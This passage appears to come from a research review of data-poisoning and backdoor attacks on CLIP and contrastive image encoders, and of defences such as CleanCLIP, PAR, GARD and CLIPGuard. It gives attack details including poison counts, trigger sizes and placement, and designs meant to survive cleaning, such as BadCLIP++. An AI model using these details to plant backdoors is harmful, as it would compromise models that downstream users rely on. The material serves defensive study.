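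Later experiments produced much stronger backdoors from similar amounts of poison. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) also trained a ResNet-50 CLIP on Conceptual Captions. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs and 98% with 300, the number that gave Carlini and Terzis 50%. Two differences between the experiments could each explain much of the gap. Bansal and colleagues made about 1.5 million weight updates (64 passes over the data in batches of 128), compared with about 88,000 for Carlini and Terzis. For the poisoned images, they wrote captions such as "a photo of a banana", which closely resemble the descriptions a zero-shot classifier uses, while Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions from the training data.

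Bansal and colleagues also measured how far a trigger moves an image's embedding. The average squared distance between the embeddings of an image and its copy with the trigger was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in the poisoned model. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the average cosine similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.19. The copies with the trigger formed their own cluster, whatever the original images showed.

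### What makes the backdoor stronger or weaker

To compare many settings without training 32 models for each, Carlini and Terzis introduced a backdoor z-score. It measures how much more similar two unrelated images become when both carry the trigger:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean similarity with trigger} - \text{mean similarity without trigger}}{\text{standard deviation without trigger}}$$

Unrelated images had an average similarity of about 0.1. After poisoning at a rate of 0.01%, adding the trigger raised this to 0.78, an increase of about five standard deviations. The paper's printed formula for this increase divides by the variance, but the reported values only make sense with the standard deviation.

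The best way to place the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. With 75 pairs, a patch always in the same corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch at random positions gave almost zero. Above about 300 pairs, random positions worked much better, and the trigger then worked anywhere in the test image. A 2-by-2-pixel patch was too small to create a backdoor, but a 4-by-4 patch was large enough.

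Larger models were easier to poison. The attack never worked on an image–text model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the z-score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. All of these models are small by current standards.

Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in a training set of 50,000 as in one of 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs. This suggests that the attack depends more on reaching a minimum number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset, a pattern researchers have also reported for language models. Three million pairs is less than 1% of CLIP's original training set, so the experiment can't show whether 300 would be enough there.

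Some backdoors worked under zero-shot classification but failed under a linear probe, so a zero-shot test can overstate the danger to someone who uses only the image encoder. It is still unclear why the results differ. The reason may be that the poison pulls triggered images towards text embeddings, which a linear probe doesn't use, so an image might end up near the word "banana" without ending up near pictures of bananas. But this should affect targeted poisoning as well, and there a linear probe misclassified the chosen image exactly when the zero-shot classifier did.

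### Defences during pretraining

A developer who suspects poison can try to stop the model from learning it. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP, which regularly breaks up the original image–caption pairs. According to *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), most training steps are ordinary, but at intervals the program strongly augments the images and matches them with captions from a changing pool. If the encoder hasn't yet learned the trigger, a street picture with a patch should receive a caption about streets, which counteracts the banana caption.

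*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) tested a defence called RoCLIP, which reduced the success of three kinds of trigger to nearly zero. One of them, a faint overlay on 90 images, succeeded 0.33% of the time. The tests used 100,000 training pairs, a thirtieth of Conceptual Captions. The attacks also predate RoCLIP, so the results don't show how well it would resist an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

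SafeCLIP tries to separate the clean pairs from the poisoned ones. It first trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on text alone, so the poisoned pairings have no effect yet. It then divides the pairs into safe and risky sets and matches images with text only in the safe set, which grows as training goes on (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *GARD*). The approach depends on poisoned pairs looking mismatched, but an adversary can avoid a mismatch by adding the trigger only to images that show the target class.

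Bansal and colleagues saw this problem with another detection method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, originally developed for supervised models. It found 65% of 1,500 poisoned pairs when they combined a noise patch with a false caption, but only three of 1,500 when the patch appeared only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas. In both cases, the attack was about as successful as without the defence.

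### Cleaning a model by fine-tuning

Most users download CLIP and have no influence on its pretraining. Bansal and colleagues designed CleanCLIP for them. It fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

The first term is CLIP's usual loss. The second is a self-supervised loss that matches each image and each text with an altered copy of itself. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are normally both 1. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that a backdoor links a pattern in images to a word in text, and that making each encoder also learn from its own type of data would weaken the link.

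They tested this with 100,000 clean pairs and four triggers, each on 1,500 training images. The table gives attack success rates:

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss alone | Self-supervised loss alone | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% |
| Faint noise overlay (Blended) | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.2% | 98.0% | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
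| Patch on images with true banana captions | 83.6% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% |

The self-supervised loss removed the backdoors, but using it alone also lowered clean accuracy from about 19% to between 11% and 13%. Adding CLIP's own loss kept clean accuracy at 18% to 19%. These accuracies are low because 3 million pairs are too few to train a good CLIP model.

To test a more useful model, Bansal and colleagues planted a backdoor in OpenAI's public CLIP by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP then cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%. More clean data helped a great deal against patches. In the smaller models, the noise patch still worked 50% of the time after fine-tuning on 50,000 clean pairs, and 10% of the time after 100,000.

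All four triggers existed before CleanCLIP, and Singh and colleagues chose new ones to get around it. They suspected that CleanCLIP works largely because its image augmentations resemble the noise in the usual triggers, which teaches the encoder to ignore noise. So they replaced the noise with coloured stripes, triangles or the word "Watermarked" in red. The new triggers often survived CleanCLIP. When the researchers increased the weight of the self-supervised loss, the striped patch's success rate stayed about the same, even at weights that damaged clean accuracy. Adding stripes to the augmentations let CleanCLIP remove a striped overlay, but not the text. This supports their explanation over the idea that training the two encoders separately breaks any link between them.

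Their own defence, PAR (short for "Perturb and Recover"), doesn't depend on strong augmentations. It pushes the model's embeddings away from those of the poisoned model while CLIP's usual loss on clean pairs keeps the model useful. For the image encoder, the distance is

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert f(x_i) - f_P(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where f_P is the poisoned encoder, f is the one being repaired and B is the number of images in the batch. PAR rewards a larger S until it passes a threshold, and does the same for text. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the push would stop once the average cosine similarity between old and new embeddings had fallen to 0.75. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

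Singh and colleagues compared the defences on a pretrained CLIP that they had poisoned by fine-tuning. They also used RoCLIP to clean the finished model, although its inventors meant it for pretraining. The attack success rates were:

| Trigger | No defence | RoCLIP | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99% | 75% | 14% | 6% |
| Noise overlay | 99% | 2% | 20% | 0% |
| Striped patch | 100% | 82% | 62% | 42% |
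| Text overlay | 96% | 59% | 42% | 18% |

Clean accuracy fell from about 57% to 53% with CleanCLIP and PAR, and to 47% or 48% with RoCLIP. PAR did best on every trigger, but its 42% for the striped patch is still high. Singh and colleagues report that PAR could remove this backdoor completely when they varied the threshold. They designed the new triggers to survive augmentation, so the attacks are adaptive against CleanCLIP but not against PAR.

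### Dependence on the pretraining loss

CleanCLIP's success also depends on how the model was pre-trained. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) trained models on poisoned datasets of 3 million and 6 million pairs. They trained some models with only CLIP's usual loss, and others with an added self-supervised loss on images and on text. The models trained with the added loss had higher zero-shot accuracy, but CleanCLIP couldn't remove their backdoors without significantly reducing that accuracy, even after extensive tuning.

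A likely reason is that such a model has already been trained with CleanCLIP's extra loss. If a backdoor formed while training was minimising both losses, fine-tuning with the same two losses should do little more to weaken it. Bansal and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. When they used CleanCLIP's combined loss during poisoned pretraining, attacks using the noise patch, the overlay and the warping still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time.

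Verma and colleagues also left a few poisoned pairs in the fine-tuning data, as might happen in practice. CleanCLIP again worked only on models trained with CLIP's loss alone. This limits the reach of CleanCLIP's original results, because several successors to CLIP, such as SLIP and DeCLIP, add self-supervised losses to improve accuracy. A user of a downloaded model would have to know which losses its developer used before relying on CleanCLIP.

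### Attacks designed to survive cleaning

Two unrelated attacks are called BadCLIP, and they require the attacker to have different kinds of access. The one in *BadCLIP* (2023) targets prompt learning, a way of adapting CLIP in which the user replaces words such as "a photo of a" with learned numbers. A small network generates these numbers from each image. The attacker trains this network together with a faint noise trigger, so that the trigger changes both the image's embedding and the class descriptions that the model compares it with. *SABRE-FL* (2025) extends this attack, which it credits to Bai and colleagues, to federated learning. The original attack's success reveals little about poisoned web data, because the attacker controls the adaptation step.

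The other BadCLIP, by Liang and colleagues, poisons image–text pairs. The attacker optimises the patch, rather than using a fixed one, so that images carrying it move closer to both pictures and descriptions of the target class. Poisoning then only has to change the model slightly, which leaves less for fine-tuning to undo. Singh and colleagues point out that the attacker needs access to the model to optimise the patch. Such access is realistic for someone who modifies a public CLIP and uploads it again, but less so for someone who poisons data for a model that doesn't exist yet.

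*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended this attack. It inserts a phrase about the target into the image's original caption instead of replacing the whole caption, so the image and text look less mismatched. The trigger resembles a QR code, which is common in photographs. During training, extra loss terms keep the embeddings of triggered images close together and move the weights to a region where small changes have little effect on the loss, so that later fine-tuning disturbs the backdoor less.

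At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time, and its success rate stayed above 99.9% under nineteen defences. Printed or other physical triggers worked 65% of the time. The poisoning rate is 30 times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used. Liang and colleagues consider both an attacker who only contributes data and one who trains and publishes the model, but only the second can use the full method, because its extra loss terms require control of the training. The failure of the nineteen defences therefore points to a risk from downloaded models more than from web-scraped data.

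They also claim to prove that the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning as long as the weights stay close to their starting values, because fine-tuning and the backdoor then push the weights in the same direction. A defence such as PAR deliberately moves the weights away from those values, so the proof may not cover it.

### Searching for the model's weak points

InverTune tries to remove a backdoor by first identifying the attacker's target class. According to Wang and colleagues, it optimises a patch that disrupts the poisoned model's predictions and treats the class the model then favours as the target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and fine-tunes the model to stop responding to it. If it picks the wrong class, the later steps deal with the wrong trigger. In Wang and colleagues' test of a backdoor for "banana", InverTune identified the class correctly when the trigger was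 a patch, but chose "screen" when the trigger was a faint pattern across the whole image.

Their own defence, GARD, doesn't guess the target. For each clean image x, it looks for two changes that move the embedding as far as possible: a faint change to the whole image and a strong change confined to one square. It then trains the encoder to give each altered image x′ the embedding of the original, by minimising

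$$1 - \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x)\big)$$

CLIP's usual loss again preserves the match between images and text. The idea is that a backdoor leaves the encoder unusually sensitive in some direction, so a search for large movements in the encoder's output will tend to find it.

Wang and colleagues tested the defences on a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32, a transformer, as the image encoder. Before any defence, all six attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. SIG uses a wave pattern as its trigger, and BadVision optimises a faint pattern over the whole image. The remaining success rates were:

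| Attack | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 31% | 41% | 6% | under 1% |
| Blended | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| SIG | 8% | 43% | 10% | under 1% |
| BadEncoder | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 77% | 20% | 5% | under 1% |
| BadVision | 18% | 12% | 56% | under 1% |

The results depend on the architecture. With a ResNet-50, PAR reduced the success rates of all six attacks to 2.5% or less, and CleanCLIP reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 20% instead of 77%. We can't predict from Singh and colleagues' results how well PAR will work on a different encoder.

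GARD needs both local and global changes. Without the local changes, BadCLIP's success rate stayed at 99.8%, and without the global changes, BadVision's was 37%. GARD also needs enough clean images. BadVision's success rate was 0.6% when GARD had 20,000 clean images, 16% with 10,000 and 88% with 1,000.

On the ViT-B/32, GARD's clean accuracy was 58% to 62% and PAR's was 52% to 55%, but the comparison favours GARD. GARD repaired the model with images from ImageNet, which was also the test dataset, whereas PAR and CleanCLIP used Conceptual Captions. Fine-tuning on the same ImageNet images with CLIP's loss alone raised accuracy above that of the undefended model. GARD's advantage in removing backdoors, however, doesn't come from its data. When Wang and colleagues gave every method the same 20,000 ImageNet images, BadNets, BadCLIP and BadVision attacks still succeeded more than 77% of the time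 against CleanCLIP and PAR.

Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows GARD's procedure and controls the training. In one, the attacker repeatedly applies GARD to a copy of the model and trains the model so that the backdoor survives. In the other, the attacker trains the model to react less to the changes that GARD searches for. Both attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time before GARD was applied and less than 1% afterwards.

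This is better evidence than the other fine-tuning defences have, but the simulated repair made only two updates at a time, while the real one makes ten passes over 20,000 images. An attacker with more computing power could simulate more of it. The tests also left out BadCLIP++ and triggers that warp the image, which neither of GARD's two kinds of change imitates directly.

### Finding the trigger in the image

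If a trigger occupies one part of an image, a defender can look for that part. In *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025) compare the objects that a poisoned CLIP recognises in a picture with those that a separate segmentation model finds. If CLIP recognises an umbrella and the segmentation model finds none, the picture may contain a trigger for "umbrella". This comparison detected 87% to 90% of triggers in their tests. They then fine-tune CLIP on a small clean dataset that concentrates on the affected classes. The method depends on the segmentation model not having the same backdoor.

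Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, clean each incoming image without changing the model. Their program, CLIPGuard, divides the image into a grid, covers one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Where it moves a lot, a segmentation model outlines the region and another program paints over it. If this greatly changes both the embedding and its similarity to the predicted class, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repainted version. The defender needs the embeddings but not the model's weights or any clean training data.

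They poisoned 10% of the images used to fine-tune CLIP, a very high rate, and tested on STL-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For four older kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to 3% on STL-10 and to 4% on the ImageNet subset. BadCLIP's success rate fell from 98% to 3% on STL-10 and from 99% to 2% on the ImageNet subset. Clean accuracy dropped by about six percentage points on STL-10 and four on the ImageNet subset. Checking each image in the ImageNet subset took about one second.

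Some of the figures are hard to interpret. A clean accuracy of about 58% is surprisingly low for ten easily distinguished classes, since Bansal and colleagues report 59.6% for a public CLIP model on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For a physical trigger on the ImageNet subset, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report success rates of 99.8% without a defence, 62.3% with CleanCLIP and 42.4% with PAR. Singh and colleagues reported the same three numbers for their striped patch. The comparison with other defences therefore needs to be repeated independently.

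Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no adaptive attack. An obvious one would spread the trigger over the whole image, so that covering any single cell changes little. CLIPGuard reduced the success of a semi-transparent overlay to about 6%, but its designers did not optimise that overlay to escape detection. An attacker could also place copies of a patch in several cells, so that covering one leaves the others working.

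## Why is less known here than about supervised learning?

One reason is that research on self-supervised learning's security started later. BadNets, an early backdoor attack on supervised classifiers, dates from 2017, while the first papers on poisoning contrastive encoders date from 2021. Four other problems have kept the gap from closing. Attacks that work in one experiment often fail in the next, and experiments cost far more than in supervised learning. Researchers have also concentrated on a few kinds of model and data, and they can't know what tasks other people will use an encoder for.

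### What was open in 2021

Jia and colleagues called the topic largely unexplored in a paper that cited 15 papers on backdoor attacks against classifiers and three on attacks against pretrained encoders. The only targeted poisoning attack they knew of, from Carlini and Terzis, needed captions, so it did not apply to encoders trained on images alone. They knew of no way to poison pretraining data so that every classifier built on the encoder would perform badly, and of no backdoor attack on graph encoders, which produce embeddings of networks of linked items. They also left open whether existing defences for classifiers would work on encoders.

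Researchers have answered some of this. PoisonedEncoder showed in 2022 that targeted poisoning can work without captions, and five other attacks plant backdoors in image encoders using only poisoned images. Kuniyilh and Machacy list an attack on graph encoders that uses changes in a graph's structure as the trigger. Several groups have built defences for CLIP. Researchers have paid less attention to attacks that lower an encoder's overall accuracy, and none of the six attacks on image encoders, from SSL-Backdoor to Noisy Alignment, is designed to do this.

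### Results that don't carry over

In *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, published in May 2026, Dai, Gao and colleagues ran all six attacks under the same conditions. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, chose "truck" as the target class and trained ResNet-18 encoders for 600 epochs, or passes over the data, with each of four methods. They then tried four of the attacks on ImageNet100. The attack success rates were:

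| Attack | CIFAR-10 (chance: 10%) | ImageNet100 (chance: 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 13% to 39% | Near chance |
| CTRL | 97.9% on SimCLR, 93.2% on SimSiam, 66% on BYOL, about 10% on MoCo v2 | Near chance |
| BLTO | 90.8% to 92.8% | About 10 points lower, with large swings during training |
| Noisy Alignment | Over 88% | Close to 100% on three methods, about 85% on MoCo v2 |
| PoisonedEncoder | About 10% | Not tested |
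| CorruptEncoder | About 10% | Not tested |

The two failures at the bottom are weak evidence of how dangerous those attacks are in their intended setting. PoisonedEncoder uses no trigger, so a test of triggers can't measure it fairly. Li and colleagues had already reported a similar result in their CTRL paper, where PoisonedEncoder reached about 11% on CIFAR-10. CorruptEncoder relies on the attacker knowing the downstream task, but Dai and colleagues tested the encoder without assuming that knowledge.

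CTRL's results are harder to explain, because three studies tested a trigger of this kind with 1% of the data poisoned and got very different results:

| Study and dataset | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam | MoCo or MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2022), CIFAR-10 | 85% | 62% | 75% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues (2023), CIFAR-10 | 98% | 62% | Not tested | 89% |
| Dai and colleagues (2026), CIFAR-10 | 98% | 66% | 93% | About 10% |
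| Li and colleagues (2022), ImageNet100 | 20% | 38% | 39% | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues (2023), ImageNet100 | 42% | 45% | Not tested | 48% |
| Dai and colleagues (2026), ImageNet100 | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |

On CIFAR-10, the studies report similar attack success rates for BYOL, but their rates for MoCo differ by almost 80 percentage points. Dai and colleagues suggest that the way MoCo v2 is trained may make it less sensitive to CTRL's fixed pattern. However, the attack succeeded in the 2023 study, which also used a slow-moving second encoder and a queue of 65,536 older embeddings, so these features alone can't explain why it failed on MoCo v2. The 2023 study used the original MoCo instead of MoCo v2, with a temperature of 0.5, about seven times the value He and colleagues used. These differences are possible causes, and so is augmentation, since Chen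 and colleagues found that blur weakens CTRL. Blur could explain Dai and colleagues' result only if they applied it to MoCo v2 and not to SimCLR, where the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Image size most likely explains the difference on ImageNet100. Dai and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide, while Li and colleagues shrank theirs to 64 pixels for the CTRL paper. The 2023 study probably used small images too, since Li and colleagues cite Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 64-pixel images, as the source of their ImageNet100. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.6% of a 64-pixel image and 0.05% of a 224-pixel image. In the CTRL paper, SSL-Backdoor succeeded less often when the patch covered less of the image, with success rates of 33% to 53% on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% to 10.2% on the 64-pixel ImageNet100.

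Dai and colleagues also blame image size for CTRL's failure, arguing that its fixed pattern becomes sparse in a larger picture. This is less convincing, because CTRL adds its pattern separately to each block of the image, and a larger image should simply contain more blocks. But their own measurements do suggest that the trigger was too weak. They compared clean and poisoned images using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference based on a neural network's features, which is zero for identical images:

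| Attack | LPIPS on CIFAR-10 | LPIPS on ImageNet100 | Backdoor on ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 0.093 | 0.00006 | Failed |
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.217 | 0.022 | Failed |
| BLTO | 0.077 | 0.124 | Worked |
| Noisy Alignment | 0.566 | 0.649 | Worked |

The two attacks that failed on ImageNet100 were the ones that changed the images least. A stronger pattern or a larger patch might make them work again, and Dai and colleagues suggest scaling the patch with the image. Their results therefore don't rule out these attacks on large images.

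Making the trigger as strong as possible isn't a solution either. In supervised learning, Li and colleagues found that the attack success rate quickly rose to about 100% as the trigger grew stronger and then stayed there. In contrastive learning, it rose and then collapsed, at a point that depended on the training method. With a square patch, the success rates were:

| Patch width in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
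|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 34.6% | 45.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| 15 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The 10-pixel patch worked best for BYOL and MoCo but was useless for SimCLR. Someone who tested only that size might have concluded that SimCLR resists patches.

Even results from the same group can differ a lot. The table above gives 57.0% for a 5-pixel patch on SimCLR, but elsewhere in the same paper Li and colleagues report 33.2% for what appears to be the same attack. The CTRL paper, also by Li and colleagues, gives success rates of both 36% and 67% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 at the same trigger strength. The choice of images to poison also mattered. On SimCLR, CTRL succeeded 85% of the time when they picked images of the target class at random, 57% when they picked the most typical ones and 31% when they picked a varied set. Because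 such choices can change the success rate by tens of percentage points, comparing figures from two papers can't show which attack is stronger.

Chen and colleagues had argued that BLTO's trigger also works on clean encoders, so the poison contributes little to its high success rate. The 2026 experiments offer some independent evidence on this. Dai and colleagues measured how much a trigger increased the average similarity between the embeddings of different images. With BYOL and BLTO's ImageNet100 trigger, the increase was 0.23 on the poisoned encoder and 0.11 on a clean encoder trained on STL10. For Noisy Alignment, the increases were 0.51 and 0.03. A good part of BLTO's effect on ImageNet100 therefore seems to come from the trigger itself. With BLTO's CIFAR-10 trigger, the increases were 0.13 and 0.04, so the trigger alone accounted for a smaller share. The comparison is indirect because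 the clean encoder was trained on a different dataset.

### The cost of an experiment

Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiment on CLIP took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or seven weeks on eight GPUs. That is about 100 GPU-hours per model, with a dataset of only 3 million pairs. If GPU time grows in proportion to the data, training one such model on 400 million pairs, as many as the original CLIP used, would take about 14,000 GPU-hours.

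High costs also limit how many times researchers can repeat an experiment. Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack succeeded 40% of the time with 3 million pairs and 20% with 15 million, but 32 models each were too few to rule out chance. A standard formula gives the number of models needed for each setting:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 40% and 20%, n is about 79. At 100 GPU-hours per model on the smaller dataset and 500 on the larger one, the comparison would take about 47,000 GPU-hours.

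Small image encoders take much less compute to train, but still far more than supervised classifiers. To reach similar clean accuracy, Li and colleagues trained their supervised models for 20 epochs and their contrastive encoders for 500. Contrastive training also processes two views of every image, so on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the supervised model processes about 1 million images and the encoder about 50 million views. The compute required helps to explain why so much of the evidence comes from small datasets and small networks.

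### Few kinds of model and data

The coverage is uneven:

| Model or data | Evidence so far | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive image encoders | Six attacks and several comparisons | Mostly 50,000 to 130,000 images |
| Image–text models | Targeted poisoning, backdoors and many defences | 3 million to 15 million pairs in Carlini and Terzis's experiments |
| Masked autoencoders | One small test by Saha and colleagues | ImageNet100 |
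| Contrastive clustering | One attack from 2026 | Three small image collections |
| Graph encoders | One attack in the review by Kuniyilh and Machacy | Not given in the review |
| Sensor data | No solid work, according to Kuniyilh and Machacy | None |

Masked autoencoders don't compare two views, so the usual explanations of how poison works in contrastive learning don't apply to them directly. Saha and colleagues found a small effect on masked autoencoders, but their fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor. Li and colleagues expect that their findings might extend to masked autoencoders but leave testing this to future work.

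DINO and its successors, another important family, train one network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, as BYOL does, and usually use transformers. Dai and colleagues name DINOv2 among the landmark models of contrastive learning, but they list only SimCLR, MoCo, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam as training methods used with the six attacks. Results for BYOL are the closest substitute, but they may not carry over. DINO matches small crops of an image with large ones, which could change how often the trigger and the target object end up in different views. Li and colleagues repeated some of their measurements with ResNet-50, ShuffleNet and MobileNet and found the same patterns, but all three, like the ResNet-18 in their main experiments, are convolutional networks rather than transformers.

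There is even less evidence from outside image recognition. In 2021, Jia and colleagues cited one backdoor attack on language models, tested on BERT and GPT-2. Both Li papers focus on images, and Li and colleagues point out that text could behave differently because an adversary can only make discrete changes to it and must preserve its meaning.

The difference in scale is also large. Kaiming He and colleagues trained MoCo on 940 million images, about 7,000 times as many as in the larger version of ImageNet100. Experiments on small datasets can show that an attack is possible, but not how many poisoned images it would need among hundreds of millions.

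### Testing without knowing the task

A developer of a supervised classifier knows its classes and can test each of them. An encoder has no classes until somebody uses it for a task, so researchers have to choose a task for their tests. Li and colleagues mostly used the same dataset for pretraining and for the downstream task, which guarantees that the classifier has the adversary's target class. When they used different datasets, the target class could be missing, so they measured the loss of accuracy on images with the trigger instead of the attack success rate. Clustering uses no class labels, so *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* measures how badly the trigger distorts the groups. Because these measures differ, the results can't be compared directly.

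An attack's measured success can also depend on which output of the system researchers examine. Dai and colleagues report that Noisy Alignment succeeded almost every time on three of the four ImageNet100 encoders. Pairs of clean images from many classes rarely get the same prediction. If a downstream classifier also put nearly all triggered images into one class, the share of matching pairs should rise from near zero to almost one. The measured increase was less than 0.01 for all four training methods, but the classifiers' lists of class probabilities became much more similar, by 0.19 to 0.85.

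Dai and colleagues suggest that single class predictions miss some of the clustering, but this is hard to reconcile with a success rate near 100%. They measured success on the encoder and agreement on classifiers trained on top of it, so the backdoor may be less effective in the classifiers than in the encoder. One of the measurements could also be wrong. Either way, their success rates for encoders may not hold in a finished system.

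### Harder to poison, equally vulnerable or easier?

Dai and colleagues write that planting a backdoor is harder in contrastive learning than in supervised learning. In their CTRL paper, Li and colleagues conclude that the two are comparably vulnerable. Kuniyilh and Machacy claim that contrastive models often need orders of magnitude fewer poisoned samples. All three claims have some support, but they are about different settings.

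The first claim concerns adversaries who can only contribute images and can't attach false labels or change the training. They have to find a trigger strength that suits a training method they may not know. The results on trigger strength support this claim, because a supervised attack keeps working as the trigger gets stronger, while a contrastive one stops. Even so, Noisy Alignment succeeded more than 88% of the time on all four methods on CIFAR-10, so an attack that is difficult to design can still work well.

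The claim of comparable vulnerability rests mainly on CTRL's best results on CIFAR-10. In 2023, Li and colleagues compared supervised and contrastive attacks directly, with 1% of the data poisoned in each case:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, frequency pattern | 66.7% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Supervised, patch | 31.5% | 83.7% | 84.2% |
| Supervised, pattern generated for each image | 99.2% | 96.4% | 98.2% |
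| SimCLR, frequency pattern | 98.3% | 98.1% | 42.4% |
| BYOL, frequency pattern | 61.5% | 82.5% | 45.1% |
| MoCo, frequency pattern | 89.1% | 88.8% | 48.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the frequency pattern worked better against SimCLR and MoCo than against the supervised model. On ImageNet100, it succeeded 98% of the time against supervised learning and less than half the time against contrastive learning. So the claim holds for the two datasets of small images but not for ImageNet100.

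The comparison probably also understates the risk to supervised models. For the first two supervised attacks, Li and colleagues poisoned only images that already belonged to the target class, so that supervised and contrastive adversaries would have the same power. A real adversary in supervised learning could often use false labels too, as the third attack does. The supervised models also trained on each poisoned image in only 20 epochs, compared with 500 for the contrastive encoders. These choices suit the paper's aim of studying how the two kinds of attack differ, but they are less suitable for deciding which kind of training is safer.

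Kuniyilh and Machacy base the claim that contrastive models are easier to poison largely on Carlini and Terzis's work with image–text models, and they also cite an attack on federated learning. The adversary writes the captions in the image–text attack and takes part in the training in the federated one. Someone who only uploads images can do neither. Dai and colleagues left image–text models out of their comparison because they consider a false caption similar to a false label.

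The low poisoning rates also make the difference look larger than it is. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor used 300 poisoned examples, not far below the 500 in the CIFAR-10 studies, so most of the gap in rates comes from dataset size. Targeted poisoning with three image–text pairs uses far fewer examples, but it changes the model's output for only one image, so a fair comparison would be with a targeted attack on a supervised model.

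## Does learning without labels protect against other kinds of attack?

When Li and colleagues wrote their CTRL paper, self-supervised models were commonly believed to be more robust than supervised ones, as earlier research had found. They attributed this to the lack of labels, which makes it harder for an adversary to influence a model's predictions. After testing backdoors, they concluded that the advantage did not extend to them. It might still hold against indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers accuracy in general, and against attacks that change a model's inputs after training.

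### Where the belief came from

Li and colleagues cite two papers for it. In the earlier one, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, studied adversarial examples, which are inputs that an adversary changes slightly so that a trained model misreads them. The usual protection is adversarial training. For each training image, the program searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the changed image. Hendrycks and colleagues kept this method, including its labels, and added a self-supervised task in which the network predicts how far an image has been rotated:

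$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(x', y) + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rotation}}(x')$$

Here x′ is the changed image and y is its label. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the models on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. A normally trained classifier got none of the attacked images right. Adversarial training raised accuracy on these images to 44.8%, and adding the rotation task raised it to 50.4%. Most of the protection therefore came from adversarial training, and every model compared had learned from labels. When they added the rotation task to a stronger form of adversarial training, the gain was only 1.2 percentage points.

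The rotation task also helped classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, reducing their average error on CIFAR-10 from 27.4% to 21.8%. The wrong labels were random, whereas an adversary would choose them to cause a particular error. In a third test, the task raised average accuracy on images with fog, blur and similar distortions from 72.3% to 76.9%.

A survey, *Self-supervised Learning* (2020), summarised the paper as showing that networks trained with self-supervision are much more robust to adversarial examples, without mentioning that the experiments also used labels and adversarial training. Even with both, the benefit was uncertain. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) found that giving more weight to the self-supervised loss made models less robust as the allowed change to the image grew, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found that the benefit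 of self-supervision increased with larger changes.

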